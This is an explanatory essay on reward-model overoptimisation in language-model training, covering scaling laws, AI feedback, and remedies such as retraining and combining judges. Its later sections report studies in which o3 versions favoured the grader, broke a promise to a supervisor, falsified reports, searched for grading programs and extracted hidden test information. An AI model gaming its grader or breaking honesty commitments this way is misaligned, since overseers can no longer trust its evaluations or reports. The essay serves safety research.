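A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, shows why even rare errors matter. The developer has the model write n answers to the same request and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the reward model is accurate, except that 1 answer in 1,000 contains an invented source that raises its score above that of any honest answer.

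| Answers written | Chance that the chosen answer has an invented source |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

An agreement study with 500 random answers would probably include none with an invented source, so the reward model would look excellent. Reinforcement learning can find the same error without generating 1,000 answers per request, because each training cycle makes the overrated kind of answer more common in the next.

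Small random errors do less damage. Suppose a score is the true quality of an answer plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution. If the variance of the errors is a quarter of the variance of true quality, an answer that scores 2 points above the mean has an expected true quality 1.6 points above the mean. Selecting high-scoring answers therefore still improves true quality, but by less than the scores suggest.

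Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the answers change. For example, longer answers may be consistently better in the reward model's training data, so it learns to favour length. Training the judged system against it then produces ever longer answers, and eventually the extra length is padding that still raises the score.

### An experiment with a known true reward

Measuring this with people would take a huge number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those choices. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked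 the gold score.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. They found that two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold score of the optimised model's answers. The scale puts the starting model's average at 0 and the standard deviation of gold scores at 1. The letter d is the distance that the model has moved from its start, defined as the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence. The KL divergence is the average, over the optimised model's answers, of

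log (probability of the answer now / probability of the answer at the start)

with natural logarithms throughout. A KL divergence of 16 means that the model is typically about 9 million times as likely to write its present answers as it was at the start. Over an answer of 100 words, that is only about 17% more per word.

The researchers fitted the constants α and β to the results. Roughly, α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β is how quickly that gain declines. Both differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model's size and training data.

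Take reinforcement learning with invented values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2:

| Distance d | KL divergence | True reward R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.72 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.67 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0.00 |
| 14 | 196 | −0.39 |

The peak is where the slope of the curve, α − β − β log d, equals zero. This gives d = e^(α/β − 1), or about 4.5 here, and a peak height of βd, or 0.90. At a distance of 12.2 the model is no better than when training began, and after that it is worse. The reward model's scores rise steadily throughout, so a developer who saw only those scores would think the model was still improving.

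Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed as the reward model grew, but β fell. This matters a lot, because lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 in the example moves the peak from 4.5 to 10.3 and raises its height from 0.90 to 1.55. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing.

Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-n sampling after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per request, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

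They also tried a common safeguard, subtracting a penalty from the reward for moving too far from the starting model. In their experiments the penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping earlier. Stopping at the peak requires knowing where it is, so somebody still has to collect human ratings during training. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 0.90 to 0.67 in the example, they would need about 315 ratings at each of the two points, even if people's ratings match the true reward exactly.

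Making the language model being trained five times as large reduced its gains from training but barely changed the distance at which it peaked. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, both very small by current standards, and neither model could have manipulated a judge on purpose. They warn that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

The gold model also leaves out the error that arises when real human labels differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. A reward model that predicted those human labels perfectly would have produced the same behaviour.

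### Later tests of overoptimisation

Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with a typical error half that of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so padding can't be the only problem. The study defined "true reward" as how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human-written ones, so it too used an AI judge in place of people.

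*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) applies the result to the question of how far a developer with a given number of human comparisons should let the model move from its starting point. The best distance must depend on the number of comparisons, because that number determines how accurate the reward model is. A distance that worked for one project is therefore not a safe default for another with fewer comparisons.

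It is less clear how often this kind of training teaches models to mislead people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reported that it does, but ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* disputes the set-up and describes a failed replication in the one setting it tested. The original programming task rewarded models for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, so programs that pass easy tests and fail hard ones are a predictable result and provide little evidence about the effects of training on human approval.

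### AI feedback in place of human labels

Gao's gold model was a research tool, but developers would soon use AI labels in practice. In December 2022 Anthropic described constitutional AI. A model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against a list of written principles and rewrote them, and the developers trained it on the rewritten versions. A model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better followed a principle. The developers trained a reward model on these choices, along with human choices about which answers were more helpful. People wrote the principles but did not label any answers as harmful or harmless.

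In 2023 researchers at Google compared this approach, which they called RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), with training on human feedback. People liked summaries from the two resulting models about equally well. This was a kind of outcome measure, because people judged the finished models and not just the labels. The result is good evidence for short summaries, which people can check fairly easily, but weaker evidence for work that people can't evaluate well themselves.

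By 2026, AI feedback is routine. Developers also rely heavily on automatic tests, such as running a program the model has written. "Grader" is now the general word for whatever scores a model's output in training. People write instructions for the graders and check samples of the scores, but they see only a tiny share of the answers that shape a model.

AI feedback changes the problem that Gao and colleagues studied. When a reward model imitates an AI judge, there is one gap between the reward model and the judge and another between the judge and people. AI labels are cheap, so developers can shrink the first gap by collecting millions of them, but this doesn't bring the judge closer to people. If the judge overrates confident answers, a reward model that copies it more accurately will overrate them more consistently. Some developers use the judge's scores directly, without a separate reward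 model, which removes the first gap but not the second.

### Models that act on what their grader rewards

A model can exploit errors in a grader even if it has no concept of a grader. For example, longer answers can become more common during training because they happen to score well. A more capable model might work out how it is being scored and aim for a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend.

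Højmark's team, from the research organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They wrote thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and meeting transcripts, in which the grader rewards one thing and users or the developer's leadership prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies the same tasks and calculated

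gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader rewards it and the other party opposes it − rate when the preferences are swapped

A large positive gap means the model's behaviour follows its beliefs about the grader. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI models behave, so that the model could not simply copy behaviour described in them.

The documents had to name two parties with opposite preferences. In early trials they described only one party's preference, and models tended to assume that the others agreed. A model that had learned that the grader likes a certain coding style might use that style because it thought users would like it too.

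Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership, planting a known flaw in each. The method mostly identified the right party. It failed for the user-pleasing model on three of four sets of tasks, where that model still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader. This is plausible, but the method has not yet passed a clean test for identifying the user.

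They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Most of the preferences concerned harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The rise was clear on some sets and weak or uncertain on others. When the documents described conflicting preferences between two parties other than the grader, the gap changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents, which is the simplest alternative explanation.

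The most worrying result involved honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

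Before reading any documents, the late version had broken the promise about as often as in the first column. It kept the promise reliably only when it expected honesty to score well. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify a report. An ordinary honesty test in that setting would show how the model behaves when it expects the grader to reward honesty, and it may behave differently otherwise.

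Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency to favour the grader. On a coding-style test, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version trained to cheat. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

None of this describes OpenAI's released version of o3, which had safety training, and o3 is now an old model. Højmark and colleagues cite signs of similar behaviour in newer models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found evidence of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the request nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task. A model can reason this way without acting on it, so counts of such reasoning are weaker evidence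 than a change in behaviour.

The effect may also depend on how a developer trains its models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment during a training course with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. This one small replication can't overturn the o3 results, and Olmo 3 probably had far less reinforcement learning than o3. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every model trained with reinforcement learning becomes a reward-seeker.

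Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) also reported encouraging results in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to train models to behave well, and improved scores on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the areas they trained on. The gains persisted when testers tried to undermine them. This shows that reinforcement learning need not make behaviour worse. But a reward-seeking model that recognised the benchmarks as tests would also score well, so it would be useful to run Højmark's experiment on these models.

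### Varied training and reward-seeking

When a model learns a shortcut, developers usually respond by making its training more varied. For example, a program trained on game levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Varying the coin's position would have made running right a poor strategy. But varied training may encourage reward-seeking, because aiming for whatever the grader rewards works in every game.

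The essay *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge as training becomes more varied. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits of a model more common.

Simple arithmetic shows how a trait can spread. Suppose that in 20% of its attempts a model thinks about what the grader will check. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the others 50%. If the next round's attempts resemble the successful ones, the share that think about the grader will be

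(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 23%

After ten such rounds it will be about 61%. Nobody rewarded thinking about the grader, but it went along with success.

A separate study, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), tested a similar calculation, which biologists call the Price equation. The study trained a model on school mathematics problems, rewarded only correct answers, and tracked 15 features of the model's internal activity over 20 training steps. The equation accurately accounted for the features' rise and fall. This supports the calculation over a short run, but only for features that were not goals or motives.

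Variety matters because it divides the training among more kinds of task. With 10,000 rounds and 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets about 1,000 rounds of practice, while with 1,000 kinds it gets about 10. A general strategy gets up to 10,000 rounds in both cases. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety always made reward-seeking win, though it took more variety when reward-seeking was rarer before training.

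The hypothesis about variety depends on practice in one task carrying over to others, which is much easier to arrange in a toy model than to demonstrate in a real one. Doing what the developers want is also a general strategy. If graders rewarded exactly that, varied training would encourage it just as much, and reward-seeking would gain an advantage only where the grader was wrong. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that training might favour, and calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise. The hypothesis is a good reason for developers to measure reward-seeking when they add new kinds of task, but not yet a reason to make training less varied.

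### Retraining, combining judges and checkable outcomes

The usual remedy for overoptimisation is to collect fresh labels on the model's latest answers and fit a new reward model before the old one becomes misleading. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to k stages of equal length, each with a new reward model:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With the values used earlier and a total distance of 8, one reward model gives a true reward of 0.67. Four reward models give 2.89, which is four times the 0.72 gained over a distance of 2. This is too high to expect in practice, because it assumes that the fourth stage is as productive as the first, although the easy improvements will already have been made. Gao and colleagues also expected the formula to fail when the stages become very short, but they did not test it.

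Experimental evidence suggests that retraining keeps judges accurate on newer models' answers. Those models had not been trained against the judges, so the results probably understate both how much accuracy judges lose and how much retraining helps. Retraining also requires new labels from people or another AI judge, and these labels repeat any errors those evaluators make.

Developers can also combine several reward models and use the lowest of their scores, so that an answer scores well only if every model rates it highly. In the invented example with 1 bad answer in 1,000, suppose three reward models each independently overrate 1 in 1,000 answers. All three would overrate only about one answer in a billion. If they all overrate the same answers, using three is no better than using one.

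In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with combined reward models and almost eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning they also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the same year Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining reward models reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it, because all the models shared some errors. Their reward models were more varied and worked better together when they came from separately trained language models than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But newer language models tend to make similar mistakes, so a developer should measure how much its judges' errors overlap before relying on a combination of them.

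For some tasks, developers can avoid learned judges entirely. RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, gives the example of a program that computes Fibonacci numbers. A test checks that the program returns 0, 1 and 55 for three positions in the sequence. The reward is 1 if all three answers are right and 0 otherwise. The textbook says that most such set-ups need no reward model, because overoptimisation is not much of a problem there. RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* adds that mathematics and code give unambiguous rewards.

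An unambiguous reward can still reinforce the wrong behaviour. A program containing only a list of those three answers would pass the Fibonacci test. Real tests are more thorough, but models have also found more elaborate ways to try to get round them. Højmark and colleagues report that versions of o3 opened or searched for the grading program in up to a third of samples on some tasks. They also cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

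Checkable outcomes help most when the check covers everything the developer cares about and the model can't tamper with it. A formal proof checker comes close because it examines every step, although someone must still confirm that the theorem is the intended one. Software tests are weaker because they cover only the cases someone included. A medical answer or an essay may have no check at all. Developers may be tempted to train mostly on what they can check, and then have to hope that good behaviour carries over to other tasks.

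### Tuning to a benchmark in science and medicine

In science, the closest parallel to training against a judge is tuning a classifier to a known test. Developers then optimise the classifier, not the galaxy or patient it judges. The Kepler team's tuning of the Robovetter on signals the team had planted was a mild case, and companies that sell medical software have an obvious incentive to do well on public image collections. Gao and colleagues note that overfitting, where a program does better on the examples used to develop it than on new ones, is a special case of the same problem.

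Suppose developers test 100 versions of a classifier on the same 400 images, and each version would be right 85% of the time in normal use. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best will typically score between 89% and 90% by chance. The developers will expect too much of that version, but it will still be right 85% of the time in normal use. Similarly, choosing answers with a reward model that makes only random errors exaggerates the gains but doesn't lower quality.

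Learned shortcuts are more serious. Højmark and colleagues mention a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of signs of the disease. This could work well as long as hospitals with many pneumonia patients supplied many of the test images, but it could fail badly elsewhere. Fitting the classifier better to the same images would not have fixed the problem.

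Even then, the patients' lungs did not adapt to the classifier. A hospital can test the program on its own X-rays and follow up its own patients, and a shortcut that worked on the developers' images will usually show up as missed cases or false alarms. An AI developer can collect new answers just as easily, but they come from a model that has been trained to produce whatever the judge overrates. Grading them with the same judge would repeat the mistake, so the developer needs an evaluator that was not used in training.
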